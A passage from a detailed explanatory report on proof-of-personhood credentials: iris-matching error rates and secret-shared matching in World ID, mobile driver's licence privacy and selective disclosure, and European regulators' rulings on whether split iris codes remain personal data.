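Even a 1% target is not very strict. If World's database had grown from zero to 18 million people at *p* = 5.6 in 10 billion, the average newcomer would have faced half the final 1% risk, and the system would have wrongly turned away about 90,000 people. To expect fewer than one wrongful refusal over the same growth, *p* would have to be below about 6 in a thousand trillion.

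The best evidence that irises can meet such targets comes from John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the iris code. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, he compared every pair of images in a set of 632,500 that the United Arab Emirates had collected at its borders from people of 152 nationalities. At reasonable thresholds, false matches occurred less than once in 200 billion comparisons.

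The false match rate is at most 5 in a trillion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer would have less than a one in 11,000 chance of being wrongly refused. With 8 billion, the chance could be as high as 4%. The true rate may well be lower, but the test had too few eyes to show it, and claiming a lower rate requires extrapolating from the distribution of distances between strangers' iris codes. *Searching for Doppelgangers* discusses such extrapolation in connection with India's enrolment of 1.2 billion citizens. It works directly only if these distances follow the same distribution in every population.

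Daugman tested his own algorithm with pictures from border cameras, so his result shows what iris codes can do but doesn't measure the Orb's performance. World's own figures are much less informative. *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD*, which reports World's results for its open-source software, uses data from the Iris Challenge Evaluation, a research contest held in 2005. It concludes that the software performed at least as well as the commercial algorithms of the time and missed fewer true matches than other open-source programs. The contest data contained only a few thousand images, too few for a tester to observe a rate of 5.6 in 10 billion, let alone one in the trillions.

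An independent test of another vendor's software gives some idea of the difficulty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public evaluation in which software searches a large set of enrolled irises. Biometric Update's *Idemia iris recognition algorithm tops leaderboard in NIST biometric accuracy testing* reports that Idemia's algorithm, the leader, searched 500,000 enrolled people using one eye. NIST set the threshold so that 1% of searches for people who were not enrolled would return a false match. At that setting, the algorithm missed 0.51% of enrolled people.

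If a newcomer has a 1% risk of a false match against 500,000 people, the chance of a false match per comparison, *p*, is about 2 in 100 million. If the vendor kept the same threshold and enrolled 18 million people, about 30% of newcomers would get a false match. The vendor would choose a stricter threshold for a larger database, but would then miss more people who come back for a second credential.

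The second kind of error, a missed match, is the one that matters for Sybil attacks, because a false match hurts an honest newcomer rather than helping a cheat. Forrester's analyst worries that alcohol, which he says widens the pupil, and eye disorders may lead iris scanners to reject legitimate users. That would be an inconvenience at a locked door, but in a uniqueness check the same failure to recognise someone would let that person enrol twice. If a cheat had the 0.51% chance from the NIST test at every visit, and the visits were independent, he would need about 200 visits on average to get a second credential. He might need fewer if he squinted or wore patterned contact lenses, unless the Orb refuses bad pictures.

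Using both eyes helps a great deal, but the designer has to choose how to combine the results. If a match in either eye counts, a cheat succeeds only when the system misses both matches. The chance of that is about one in 38,000, down from 0.51% with one eye, if the two errors are independent. However, an honest newcomer's risk of a false match roughly doubles. If both eyes have to match, false matches become extremely rare, but cheats succeed about twice as often as with one eye. Bloemen and colleagues describe the second eye as protection against missed matches, which suggests that World counts a match in either eye. That is the right choice for stopping duplicates, but it makes a tiny *p* even more important.

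### Matching codes that nobody holds whole

Someone has to store millions of iris codes so that each newcomer's code can be compared with them. A thief who stole the database could try to link the codes to other biometric records, and people can't replace their irises. World at first stored whole codes. Biometric Update, citing the company's announcement, reported that World moved the codes in May 2024 to a system that splits each one among several parties, and that it deleted the earlier system and the codes in it.

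The method is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can see. In the version that Bloemen and colleagues describe, three parties each hold one share of every code. The shares come from points on a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 1. The Orb picks a random slope, say 4, and draws a line that starts at 1 and rises by 4 with each step. The points at steps one, two and three are 5, 9 and 13. The Orb divides each number by seven and keeps the remainder, which gives 5, 2 and 6, and each party gets one of these.

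A party that holds only the 5 learns nothing, since for every possible secret there is some slope that would lead to a 5. Two parties who put their numbers together can draw the line and read off where it starts. (The real protocol uses larger numbers and packs two bits into each share, but the principle is the same.)

The parties can also compare codes without putting any of them back together. World's software first rewrites each bit, so that a 1 becomes −1, a 0 becomes +1 and a masked bit becomes 0. To compare two codes, it multiplies them place by place and adds up the results. Where two bits agree, the product is +1, and where they differ, it is −1. If *M* bits are usable and *D* of them differ, the sum is therefore *M* − 2*D*. A Hamming distance below a threshold *t* means the same as

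*M* − 2*D* > (1 − 2*t*) × *M*

In the eight-bit example above, seven bits were usable and two differed, so the sum is 3. With a threshold of 0.3, the right-hand side is 2.8, and the codes match.

Each party multiplies its own shares of the two codes and adds up the products locally. Each share is a point on a straight line, and multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine. All three parties must therefore take part in a comparison, even though any two could rebuild a stored code. They then run another protocol that tests the sum against the threshold and reveals only the result. They can also combine the results for the whole database into a single yes or no, so that nobody learns which earlier code matched.

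Checking one newcomer against 18 million people, with two eyes each and 31 rotations per eye, takes about 1.1 billion code comparisons. An earlier system, meant to help charities stop people from registering twice for aid, needed 40 seconds to check a database of 8,000 people with one encryption method. Sharing each bit as a larger number, so that the parties can compare codes by multiplying and adding, cuts the data they exchange from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes for every million stored codes. Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion comparisons a second by giving each party eight Nvidia H100 processors.

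World launched a later version, "anonymized multi-party computation", in May 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives its speed as up to 50 million comparisons a second. This roughly matches the earlier figure if each of these comparisons covers both eyes and all the rotations.

According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the node operators are Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and three universities: Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, KAIST in South Korea, and Berkeley, through its centre for responsible decentralised intelligence. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node. This is an improvement over one company's database because none of these organisations can read a code on its own.

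In the three-party design, a code is exposed if two parties collude, or if someone hacks or legally compels both. The 2025 list has four names, so the number of parties needed to expose a code may have changed. Bloemen and colleagues also assume that every party follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from the data it sees. A party that deliberately sends wrong numbers could spoil the result, for instance by hiding a duplicate. The researchers write that the protocol can be strengthened against this and that they had run preliminary experiments.

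The researchers expect the parties' machines to sit in the same data centre, because comparing ten newcomers a second against a database of ten million codes requires about 130 gigabytes of traffic a second. If so, the parties are less separate than their names suggest, since the company that runs the data centre may have physical access to all the shares.

Splitting the codes also doesn't protect them before the split, when the Orb captures both of Mira's irises in full, along with her face.

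### Audits, and attacks on the Orb

Least Authority, a security auditing firm, has reviewed the matching system several times. Its *World* (2024) lists a first report in April 2024 and a second in November 2024, after World had increased the number of parties from two to three and changed how it made the shares. Its *Audit of SMPC Protocol 3rd Review* (2025) followed in February 2025.

World also commissioned audits of the programs that run on the blockchain. According to a copy of the project's white paper on World DAO, Nethermind audited these programs, and the project fixed 92.6% of the issues Nethermind found, reduced the harm from another 3.7%, and only acknowledged the rest. Nethermind later became one of the operators of the matching system, so it is less independent of World than an outside auditor would ideally be.

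An audit of the matching system can show that the parties learn only what they should, but not whether an Orb would accept a fake eye. When World launched, Fortune (2023) warned that a flaw in the Orb's code might expose iris scans, that a corrupt insider might modify a device to keep people's data, and that criminals might build counterfeit Orbs. Nobody had reported any such attacks at the time.

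A counterfeit Orb would be especially damaging because the uniqueness check cannot detect codes from eyes that do not exist. A string of 12,800 random bits differs from every real code in about half its places, so it matches nobody and passes as a new person's code. No single operator would notice, since each sees only meaningless shares. An attacker who could make the system accept codes from his own device could therefore register as many fake people as he liked. An attacker with fake eyes that could fool a genuine Orb could do the same, but more slowly, because he would have to hold each one up to the cameras.

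Everything after the scan therefore depends on the liveness check and the Orb's ability to prove that it is genuine. Bloemen and colleagues assume in their protocol that the Orb has already dealt with liveness. If that assumption fails, one attacker can get a million credentials even if the matching is mathematically perfect.

### From one key to an account

Once Mira has passed, her credential works much like the one in the forum example. In the version of World ID that Worldcoin documented before a 2026 redesign, her phone generates a private key, publishes a commitment to it on a blockchain and uses the key to make the proofs and codes it sends to services.

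World stores the list as a Merkle tree. Its software hashes the entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single value remains. To prove that Mira's entry belongs to the tree, her phone needs only the neighbouring value at each level. For 18 million entries that is 25 values, so the proof stays small.

The lost-phone problem was severe in this version. If Mira lost her only key, a second trip to the Orb would not by itself help. The matching system would match her eyes to her earlier scan and report a duplicate, and if it had combined all its results into a single yes or no, nobody could tell which old entry to cancel. Worldcoin said in its documentation that protocol-level recovery was still to come, and left the makers of wallet apps to offer a recovery method in the meantime.

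Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes World ID 4.0, which World presented on 17 April 2026, as a move from a credential tied to one device to an account. Mira's entry in the public registry now stands for her account instead of a single key. She can attach several keys to the account, such as one on her phone and one on a tablet. If she loses the phone, she can use the tablet to cancel the phone's key and add a new one. This process, called key rotation, doesn't require another scan.

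If Mira loses every key, an optional recovery agent can help, according to Coinlive. But an agent that can add a new key to her account for her could presumably also do so without her permission, so she has to choose between the risk of being locked out and the risk of trusting someone else. Allowing several keys also creates a risk, because a holder can attach a key on another person's device and nothing unusual would appear in World's registry.

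Mira's codes at the forum and the shop must stay the same when her key changes, or she could escape a ban by replacing the key. Computing the codes from her account's permanent place in the registry would keep them the same, but that place is only a number below about 18 million, so anybody could try them all, just as the issuer could in the example with nine-digit tax numbers.

World ID 4.0 appears to deal with this by using outside computers. Coinlive mentions nodes that run an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), which is related to Chaum's blind signature. Mira's phone disguises its request, and the nodes scramble it with a secret they hold, without receiving the original. The phone then removes the disguise to get a code that nobody could compute without the nodes' help. A permanent account number can then produce permanent codes that outsiders cannot guess, as long as the nodes'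 secret does not leak.

Each code in the new version can also be used only once, a change World lists among its privacy improvements as "one-time-use nullifiers". A separate session feature lets a service recognise a returning user. World goes further in its announcement about the signature company DocuSign, claiming that sessions can confirm "the same verified human is present" throughout an interaction (quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*).

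Matt Moynahan, the chief executive of GetReal Security, objects in the same article that World ID is a "point-in-time verification system", built for consumers rather than companies. He is not neutral, because his firm works on the same problem, but he has the stronger argument on this point. A key shows only that somebody has access to Mira's account, so confirming that Mira herself is present requires checking her again. World sells a separate face check for that purpose.

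### Who has enrolled, and how

World's figures come from the company and are not all consistent. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives a company count of about 17.9 million people in April 2026 and cites a Wall Street Journal report that only 1.1 million of them were in North America. That month, Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity said that 18 million people had scanned their irises and used their credentials 150 million times. About a week later, a World press release quoted him as saying that World ID had been used "more than 450 million times".

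The company may have counted different things as a use. One trade report in June 2026 gave an unconfirmed figure of 450 million sign-ups. This is probably a misreading of the number of uses, since it would mean sign-ups had grown 25-fold in two months. With 18 million sign-ups, World ID covers about one person in 450 worldwide, so a website that accepted nothing else would turn away almost everybody.

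That may be one reason World now offers easier ways to get verified. Axios lists three levels (a selfie, an official identity document and the Orb), and each company that uses World ID decides which it will accept. The selfie check relies on face biometrics and is meant "for specific use cases", according to Biometric Update. World had already experimented with weaker levels. Worldcoin's *Verification Levels*, from an earlier version of the system, rated a check only that a device was unique as "medium" evidence of humanness.

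Only the Orb level includes an in-person bodily check. A selfie reaches World from a camera that the user controls, so it shares the weakness that Adler and colleagues found in other remote checks. The 18 million irises scanned by Orbs do not strengthen an account opened with a selfie, so a service that advertises "World ID" without naming the level has not said whether its users were checked in person.

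The document level is harder to classify. As in the earlier passport example, Mira can use the document from home, and any in-person check took place when she got it.

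## Can a mobile driver's licence prove that someone is a person?

Mira may have passed a bodily check without using an Orb, because a licensing office looked at her and her documents before issuing her licence. A mobile driver's licence puts the result of that check on her phone, with the issuing authority's digital signature. A website can verify this signature, but a photograph of a plastic card has no such signature.

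The licence is therefore strong evidence that Mira exists. It is much less useful for showing a forum that she has only one account there, unless she also tells the forum who she is.

### What the licensing office checks

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the officials who issue driver's licences in the United States and Canada. Its *Mobile Driver's License (mDL) Implementation Guidelines* (2026) require an authority to create each person's identity record in person. The licence holder can then load the licence onto a phone at home. The authority must compare the holder's face or another biometric with its records and confirm something the holder has or knows, such as the plastic card or a password.

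American states share a system that limits each person to one driver record, and Canada has a similar agreement. But one record can lead to several credentials. Some jurisdictions let a person hold both a driver's licence and a separate identification card, and some let residents also hold identity credentials from other jurisdictions. An authority may also put the same licence on a person's phone and tablet.

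A false record is a more serious problem than a spare card. AAMVA expects fraudsters who can't forge a mobile licence to try harder to get a false identity into an authority's records and collect a genuine licence for it. Its guidelines don't cover how an office should establish identity, and each authority decides how closely to follow them. Practices differ enough that a June 2026 presentation published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, proposes a common way to describe them, though the proposal was still under discussion.

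### Revealing one field at a time

An international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, sets out the format. The authority starts with a list of fields about Mira, such as her name, date of birth, portrait and licence number, and a field that says only whether she is over 18. For each field *a*ᵢ it picks a long random string *r*ᵢ, called a salt, and computes

*h*ᵢ = hash(*a*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

It puts all the hashes in one file with an expiry date and a public key from Mira's phone, then signs it. Her phone receives the signed file, the fields and the salts.

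Suppose a shop asks whether Mira is over 18, and she agrees to answer.

1. Her phone sends the "over 18" field, the salt for that field and the signed file.
2. The shop hashes the field with the salt and looks for the result in the file.
3. The shop checks the authority's signature on the file.
4. The phone uses its private key to authenticate data from this session, and the shop checks the result against the public key in the file.

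The shop also receives the hashes of Mira's name and date of birth, but the salts stop it from working out the name or date from them. There are fewer than 40,000 plausible birth dates, so without a salt the shop could hash them all and see which one matched.

The fourth step stops a thief from using a copy of the licence on another phone, because the private key stays in a protected part of the original phone. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes two ways to do this step. The phone can make an ordinary signature, or it can compute a code from a temporary key that it shares with the shop. The shop could have computed that code itself, so it can't later use the code to prove to anyone else that Mira was there.

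The authority signs a statement that Mira is over 18. Her phone could work this out from her birth date, but according to AAMVA, the standard's designers chose a signed statement so that the shop wouldn't have to trust the phone's calculation.

Mira can choose which fields to share, but according to AAMVA, if a service asks for her portrait, she can't share anything else without it, though the app must let her back out. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) claims that the standard always requires the phone to send the portrait. AAMVA is more likely to be right, since it specifies when the portrait is required and tells app makers how to handle a refusal. The portrait is useful at a counter, where a clerk can compare it with the customer.

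### Showing the licence to a website

ISO/IEC's *Personal identification* (2025), the second edition of ISO/IEC TS 18013-7, describes three ways to present a mobile driver's licence over the internet. The phone can send the data straight to the website, or use OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, a protocol that also handles other kinds of credential. The third way, added in the 2025 edition, uses the browser's Digital Credentials interface. A web page requests certain fields from the browser, which passes the request to a wallet app. The app shows the licence holder which fields the site requested and, if they agree, encrypts the answer and returns it.

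Online requests allow relay attacks. A crook might start opening a bank account in Mira's name, receive the bank's request for her licence and forward it to her, disguised as an age check on a site he runs. If her phone responds, the bank receives her genuine licence and gives the crook the account. The phone's response therefore has to be tied to the channel through which the request originally came. A browser can help because it can identify the site making the request. AAMVA requires this protection in any additional interface that phone apps use to share licence data.

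Even a secure connection doesn't establish who is holding the phone. ISO/IEC leaves it to the website, like the clerk in a shop, to match the data to the person. AAMVA requires the phone to authenticate Mira shortly before it releases any data, for instance with a PIN or a fingerprint. A PIN shows only that somebody could unlock her licence. The website could ask for her portrait and compare it with a selfie, but that would bring back the remote camera check and reveal her appearance to the site.

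AAMVA is also preparing for what it calls a pre-matched transaction. The system would confirm that the right person was using the phone just before sharing any data, so the website wouldn't need the portrait. Mira would first have to link herself to the phone at the licensing office, or under remote supervision on equipment the authority controls. Engineers are still developing the technology.

### One person, one account

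Suppose the forum accepts mobile licences and wants to limit each person to one account. As with British Columbia's credential, it has to choose between asking for an "over 18" answer, which is the same for every adult, and asking for a licence number, which identifies Mira.

The "over 18" answer can also let different services link a person's visits. If Mira's phone sends the same signed file to the forum and the shop, both receive the same signature and phone key. They can then compare records and see that one person visited both. Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* reports that a study for Germany's national consumer federation found this risk in the design of the country's identity wallet.

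The repeated signature harms Mira's privacy, but the forum can't depend on it to catch second accounts. Her tablet has its own key and signed file, and the file on her phone changes whenever the authority renews it. AAMVA recommends that a file last no more than 30 days.

Mira's phone could create a separate pseudonym for each service by computing, for example, hash(licence number, "forum") and proving in zero knowledge that the number came from a genuine licence. But the authority knows every licence number it has issued, so it could find the name behind each account, just as an issuer could with guessable tax numbers. Using the phone's public key instead of the number wouldn't help, because AAMVA requires the authority to keep a record of that key too.

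The code therefore has to include a secret that the authority doesn't know and that Mira can't replace at will. The authority could fix the secret without seeing it by adding a field with a commitment to the secret and refusing to sign a different commitment for her later. It would then face the same lost-phone problem as other issuers of personhood credentials.

The phone already has one secret that the authority doesn't know, its private key. But the protected chips in today's phones generally use such a key only to make standard signatures. These normally include fresh randomness, so the forum would get a different result at every visit. Mira's tablet would also give different results from the phone.

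### Single-use credentials and zero-knowledge proofs

The EU's identity wallet has the same linking problem. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) explains that the wallet's designers followed the driver's licence format and had issuers sign lists of salted hashes. To avoid showing the same signature twice, the first wallets fetch credentials in batches and use each one only once. Each credential has its own salts, key and signature, so if Mira shows one to the forum and another to the shop, they can't match the signatures.

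This protects her from the two services but not from the issuer, which made all the signatures and can recognise them. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* concludes that an issuer and any one service can always link a user if they work together. Mira's wallet also has to fetch more credentials when it runs out, which gives the issuer some idea of how often she uses them. As with blind-signed tokens, the forum can't tell if she comes back to open a second account.

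A zero-knowledge proof hides the signature itself. Mira's phone proves that it has a file with a valid signature from the authority, that the file lists her as over 18, and that the phone holds the matching private key. The proof shows the forum neither the file nor the key, so even the authority couldn't recognise her from it. The authority doesn't have to change how it signs licences, which appeals to governments that have already issued them.

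The usual signature scheme, ECDSA, is awkward to handle inside such a proof. In 2024, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google published a much faster method. Google released the code in 2025 as a library called Longfellow. eid-privacy (2025), a blog that assessed the method for Switzerland's electronic ID, reports that in Frigo and shelat's test, a Pixel 6 Pro took 1.17 seconds to prove that a licence was genuine and unrevoked, belonged to that phone and showed the required age. Checking the proof took 0.68 seconds. The security firm Trail of Bits has reviewed the code, and the developers have fixed the high-severity problems.

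Microsoft's Crescent does most of its computation in advance. When Mira adds a licence, the software builds a long proof that the licence is valid. It randomises this proof again for each use so that services can't match two uses. Each use takes about a second, but preparing a mobile licence took 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes of memory on a workstation, and that test didn't include the proof that the phone holds the right key. Crescent also depends on public parameters that someone has to generate honestly, because anyone who kept the random numbers behind them could forge proofs. Longfellow doesn't need the preparation or the parameters.

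eid-privacy also rates Longfellow as safe against quantum computers and Crescent as not. This applies only to the proofs. A large quantum computer could still forge the authority's ECDSA signature, and then prove possession of a licence that the authority never issued.

For personhood, though, Crescent has the advantage of being easier to extend. The proofs in these tests establish facts such as validity and age, but don't produce a code for each service. To produce one, a developer would have to add Mira's secret and the calculation of her code to the proof. eid-privacy considers such extensions possible with Crescent but very difficult with Longfellow, which lacks good tools for writing new kinds of proof.

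The table compares the options on the assumption that the authority keeps records of the licences it signs. It leaves out other clues, such as email addresses.

| What Mira's phone sends | Can the forum spot a second account? | Can the forum and the shop match her? | Can the authority name her from the forum's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 18" with the ordinary signed file | Only on the same device, until the file changes | Yes, while the signature or key stays the same | Yes |
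| Her licence number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A code made from her licence number, with a proof | Yes | Only by trying possible numbers | Yes |
| "Over 18" from a single-use credential | No | No | Yes |
| A zero-knowledge proof of "over 18" | No | No | No |
| A code made from a secret that the authority fixed unseen, with a proof | Yes | No | No |

Instead of having the licensing office add the secret, Mira could show her licence once to a separate issuer, which would record that her licence number has been used and then sign a commitment to her secret. Porcelli proposes much the same for the EU wallet. A separate issuer seems the most practical way to use a mobile licence for proof of personhood, because licensing offices wouldn't have to change what they do.

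### Does the authority learn where Mira uses it?

So far, Mira's phone has answered the shop without contacting the authority. ISO/IEC 18013-5 calls this device retrieval and requires every mobile licence to support it. But the standard also allows server retrieval, in which the phone gives the shop a token that identifies Mira and her licence. The shop sends the token to the authority and receives her data. The authority then learns which shop she is dealing with and when.

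At an industry workshop, Utah's privacy officer, Chris Bramwell, and two colleagues raised the problem of licences that can report back to their issuer, according to Biometric Update's *'mDL don't phone home'*. Critics objected that a licence could follow the international standard and still contain this feature without the holder knowing. On 2 June 2025, privacy groups and technologists published a statement called "No Phone Home", which urged governments not to deploy identity systems that report back to the issuer (Sporny, 2025).

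The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the signatories, argues in *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* that the government shouldn't find out when Mira shows a digital licence in a shop, just as it doesn't when she shows a plastic one. The Identity and Access Forum, an industry group, replied in *Statement from the Identity & Access Forum Steering Committee on mDL Privacy* (2025) that it too opposed all surveillance through digital identity, including by governments, and reaffirmed its support for mobile licences.

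AAMVA and its critics both oppose tracking, but they disagree about how much protection a rule can give while the standard still includes server retrieval. AAMVA's guidelines prohibit server retrieval. They also forbid authorities, companies and services from tracking holders unless a law requires it, as it may when a pharmacy sells medicine containing ephedrine. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* welcomes the prohibition but calls on the industry to eliminate such capabilities entirely. The critics have a good point, because an authority can ignore guidelines, and a later government could switch the feature on. AAMVA has some leverage, since it sets minimum requirements for the authorities whose public keys it distributes to services.

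If the shop asks the authority whether Mira's licence has been revoked, it reveals her visit. If it instead downloads a list that covers many licences and looks hers up privately, the authority learns only that someone fetched the list. Blockchain Commons quotes Sporny's warning that people could mistake the download for phoning home, though he considers it far less intrusive.

Utah has put some of these protections into law. Its SB 275, in force since 6 May 2026, sets up a state-endorsed digital identity and a bill of rights for its users. The first right is that a person's identity is innate and "independent of the state" (State of Utah, *Utah SB 275*, 2026). The law also protects people's right to use a physical ID, refuse a digital one, disclose only selected attributes and be free from tracking, according to Mobile ID World's *Utah SB 275 Sets Privacy and Selective Disclosure Standards*.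 Participating businesses have duties concerning consent, what they use data for and loyalty to the user, according to Husch Blackwell's *Utah SB 275's "Digital Identity Bill of Rights"*.

The ACLU (2026) called the law the best state effort it had yet seen, though lacking in some respects. These rights would help Mira keep her visits private, but they don't let the forum recognise her second account. Lawmakers singled out proof of age as the use in the bill's summary.

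### Who has one, and what they use it for

In early 2026, 21 American states were issuing mobile licences, according to *Digital IDs and Mobile Driver's Licenses* (Miller, 2026). By July, at most 23 jurisdictions were issuing them, because AAMVA (2026) said that more than half of the issuing jurisdictions belonged to its key-sharing service when Iowa became the twelfth member. Oklahoma has since become the thirteenth, according to *Oklahoma Joins mDL DTS* (AAMVA, 2026).

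The number of people with a mobile driver's licence varies widely by state. SpruceID's *Where Are mDLs Used Today?*, a vendor's page, lists more than 3 million holders in California, where the licence is still officially a pilot. Virginia DMV's *Virginia Mobile ID Gains Momentum with Major Adoption Milestone* (2026) reported just over 100,000 in March 2026. New York was approaching 250,000 in June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *American mDL uptake suggests digital ID mass adoption caught in the slow lane*. These figures come from different dates and can't be added up into a national total.

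People can show the licence at some airport checkpoints, but few online services seem to accept it. The identity company Trinsic described private uses involving Amazon, Uber and Chime as "coming soon". Miller found that merchants, agencies and other institutions were slower to accept the licences than issuers were to provide them. American guidance on using the licence online is also new. AAMVA first included it in May 2025, according to Keesing Technologies, and revised it in June 2026.

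Banks have a strong reason to want the licence because they must identify their customers. Yet the OpenID Foundation's *Proposed mDL Metadata Framework to support KYC CIP Compliance* (2025) argues that existing standards lack a consistent, machine-readable way for banks to establish trust in the outside issuers and wallets they would rely on. In March 2026, the US standards institute NIST published *Digital Identities* (2026), a draft guide to presenting the licence online, and was still asking for comments on its threat model.

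Each EU country must offer at least one identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Certain private services must accept the wallets a year later, but people can choose whether to use one (The Legal 500, *European Digital Identity Wallets*, 2026). The wallets can hold a mobile driver's licence along with other credentials.

Reports disagree about how many countries will have their EU digital identity wallets ready on time. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported in October that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they were ready. Six other countries had test versions, 17 were still working on their wallets and Bulgaria admitted it would be late. A month earlier, Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок* named only Bulgaria, Germany and the Netherlands as likely to miss the deadline. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet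 deadline nears as Europe's rollout picture remains uneven* reported that Italy, France and Finland were ahead, Greece was still testing privately and Sweden was not expected to have a wallet before 2028.

The sources may disagree partly because they define "ready" differently, since some countries are adapting apps they already had. Certification is a stricter test. A few weeks before the deadline, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* found no national wallet listed as certified on the European Commission's website. An executive at the identity company Signicat said the formal requirements might not all be in place until late 2027.

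Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 without pseudonymous logins, which it will add later. Even then, a forum couldn't rely on these logins to limit each person to one account, because users will be able to replace their login with a new one.

None of these American or European programmes appears to offer proof of personhood today, as distinct from proof of age or name. World ID's document level is the closest service in use, since it accepts an official document as evidence for a credential that need not reveal the holder's name. In September 2026, World also released a toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs on phones. McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, describes it as a tool for age checks, digital identity and other kinds of verification.

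## What do these checks cost in privacy and access?

A personhood credential can hide Mira's name from a forum, but to get one she has to give the issuer information about herself. Her privacy depends both on what the issuer collects and keeps when she enrols and on what the forum and other services learn each time she uses the credential. A scheme can protect her privacy well at one of these stages but poorly at the other.

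| Check | What somebody may keep after checking Mira | What the forum learns when she signs up |
|---|---|---|
| She uploads a photo of her driver's licence | The forum or its contractor may keep the scan | Everything printed on the licence |
| She shares "over 18" from a mobile driver's licence | The licensing authority keeps the record it already had | That she is an adult, plus a signature that other services may be able to match |
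| An Orb scans her irises | Several organisations keep pieces of her iris codes | A code that is useless elsewhere |
| An issuer checks her passport and gives her a personhood credential | The issuer keeps a record that someone has used the passport | A code that is useless elsewhere |

World ID is designed to require a lot from Mira once and very little afterwards, but using it also leaves traces. Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, BayLDA (2025), leads the EU's supervision of World because World's European subsidiary is based there. It found that World always received a user's IP address (their internet connection's network address) when they used World ID. If World and the forum compared their logs, they might be able to link Mira's forum account to her World app by matching the address and time, despite the cryptography. BayLDA examined the system as it was in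 2023 and 2024, and World has since redesigned it.

### An iris cannot be reissued

Mira can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen key on her phone, but she can't replace her irises. BayLDA points out that she would have to lose the eye or have an operation on the iris to change her iris code. She also can't give a false answer to an iris scan, as she could when asked for a name or phone number, and BayLDA notes that political dissidents may need to lie about who they are.

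El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains a person's iris code can impersonate them. This risk applies to systems that accept an iris as proof of identity. World ID uses the key on Mira's phone instead, so a thief with her iris code couldn't log in to her forum account. But the thief could identify Mira by comparing the code with another collection of irises, such as one held by a border agency.

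World told BayLDA that outsiders could not link its iris codes to people, because ordinary photos contain less detail than the Orb captures with high-resolution cameras and infrared light, and because its algorithm was not public. BayLDA replied that the algorithm was a slightly modified version of Daugman's standard method, which a capable attacker could rebuild. The attacker's copy of an iris code would only have to be similar to the original.

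World is probably right about most ordinary snapshots today, especially those of dark eyes, whose patterns show up much better in infrared. The point about secrecy is weaker, since World now describes its iris software as open source. The codes also have to stay safe for as long as their owners live, so their safety depends on the cameras and databases that will exist in thirty or fifty years.

BayLDA reprimanded World for keeping whole iris codes unencrypted in its database from July 2023 until May 2024. World objected that it had protected the database with encryption and access restrictions far beyond industry standards. It now splits each code into pieces held by several organisations. If one organisation's pieces leak, they can in principle all work together to replace every piece with a new one, but this doesn't help once a thief has enough pieces to rebuild a code.

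### Is a split iris code still personal data?

The answer determines whether Mira has a legal right to make World delete it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, meaning information about a person who is or could be identified. World argued that its iris codes had never been personal data because it didn't link them to names or World IDs, and that splitting the codes made this even clearer. On this view, World deleted the whole codes voluntarily in May 2024 and had no duty to delete the pieces.

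BayLDA objected mainly that World uses the pieces to distinguish one person from everyone else, so that it can refuse her a second credential. BayLDA concluded that this use made the pieces personal data, whether or not anyone could put them back together.

BayLDA also thought that putting the pieces of a code back together would be fairly easy. In the version World introduced in May 2024, two companies held the pieces, Worldcoin Europe and the German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity. Both acted on the Worldcoin Foundation's instructions, used Amazon's cloud service, and received each newcomer's whole code for the comparison. World replied that its contracts prohibited the companies from merging the pieces, under penalty, and that nobody could plausibly hack both databases. BayLDA answered that the Foundation could change its instructions or waive the penalty, and that a skilled attacker,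 Amazon, or a government with a disclosure request might obtain both pieces.

These worries about reassembly apply less to World's current system, in which universities and an outside company hold the pieces. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, was less critical of this system in an interview for DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. He said there would be no personal information as long as nobody had all the pieces and this was "really enforceable and really guaranteed". He planned to ask outside scientists to check. His remark is hard to reconcile with BayLDA's main objection, because the new system is also meant to recognise people who return.

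Colombia's regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, has since taken the stricter view. ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* reports that World argued on appeal that encrypted, split and distributed codes were no longer personal data. The regulator held that these techniques don't remove the link to a person as long as the system can still identify that person. It ordered World to close its biometric operations in the country, delete everything it had collected there, including iris codes, and have an independent body certify the deletion. World cannot appeal further within that process.

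The stricter view seems more convincing. Splitting the code does protect Mira from a thief or a dishonest employee at a single organisation. But if she visits an Orb again in ten years, the system should still recognise her, and treating the pieces as anonymous would give her no right under data protection law to stop this recognition.

### Can Mira take her iris back?

In its consent form, World asked Mira for consent to scan her eyes and compare the resulting code with everyone else's. But it relied on its "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that doesn't require consent, to keep the code and compare it with those of people who joined later. Mira could therefore withdraw her consent only between ticking the box and finishing the scan, which might be a few minutes or a few days.

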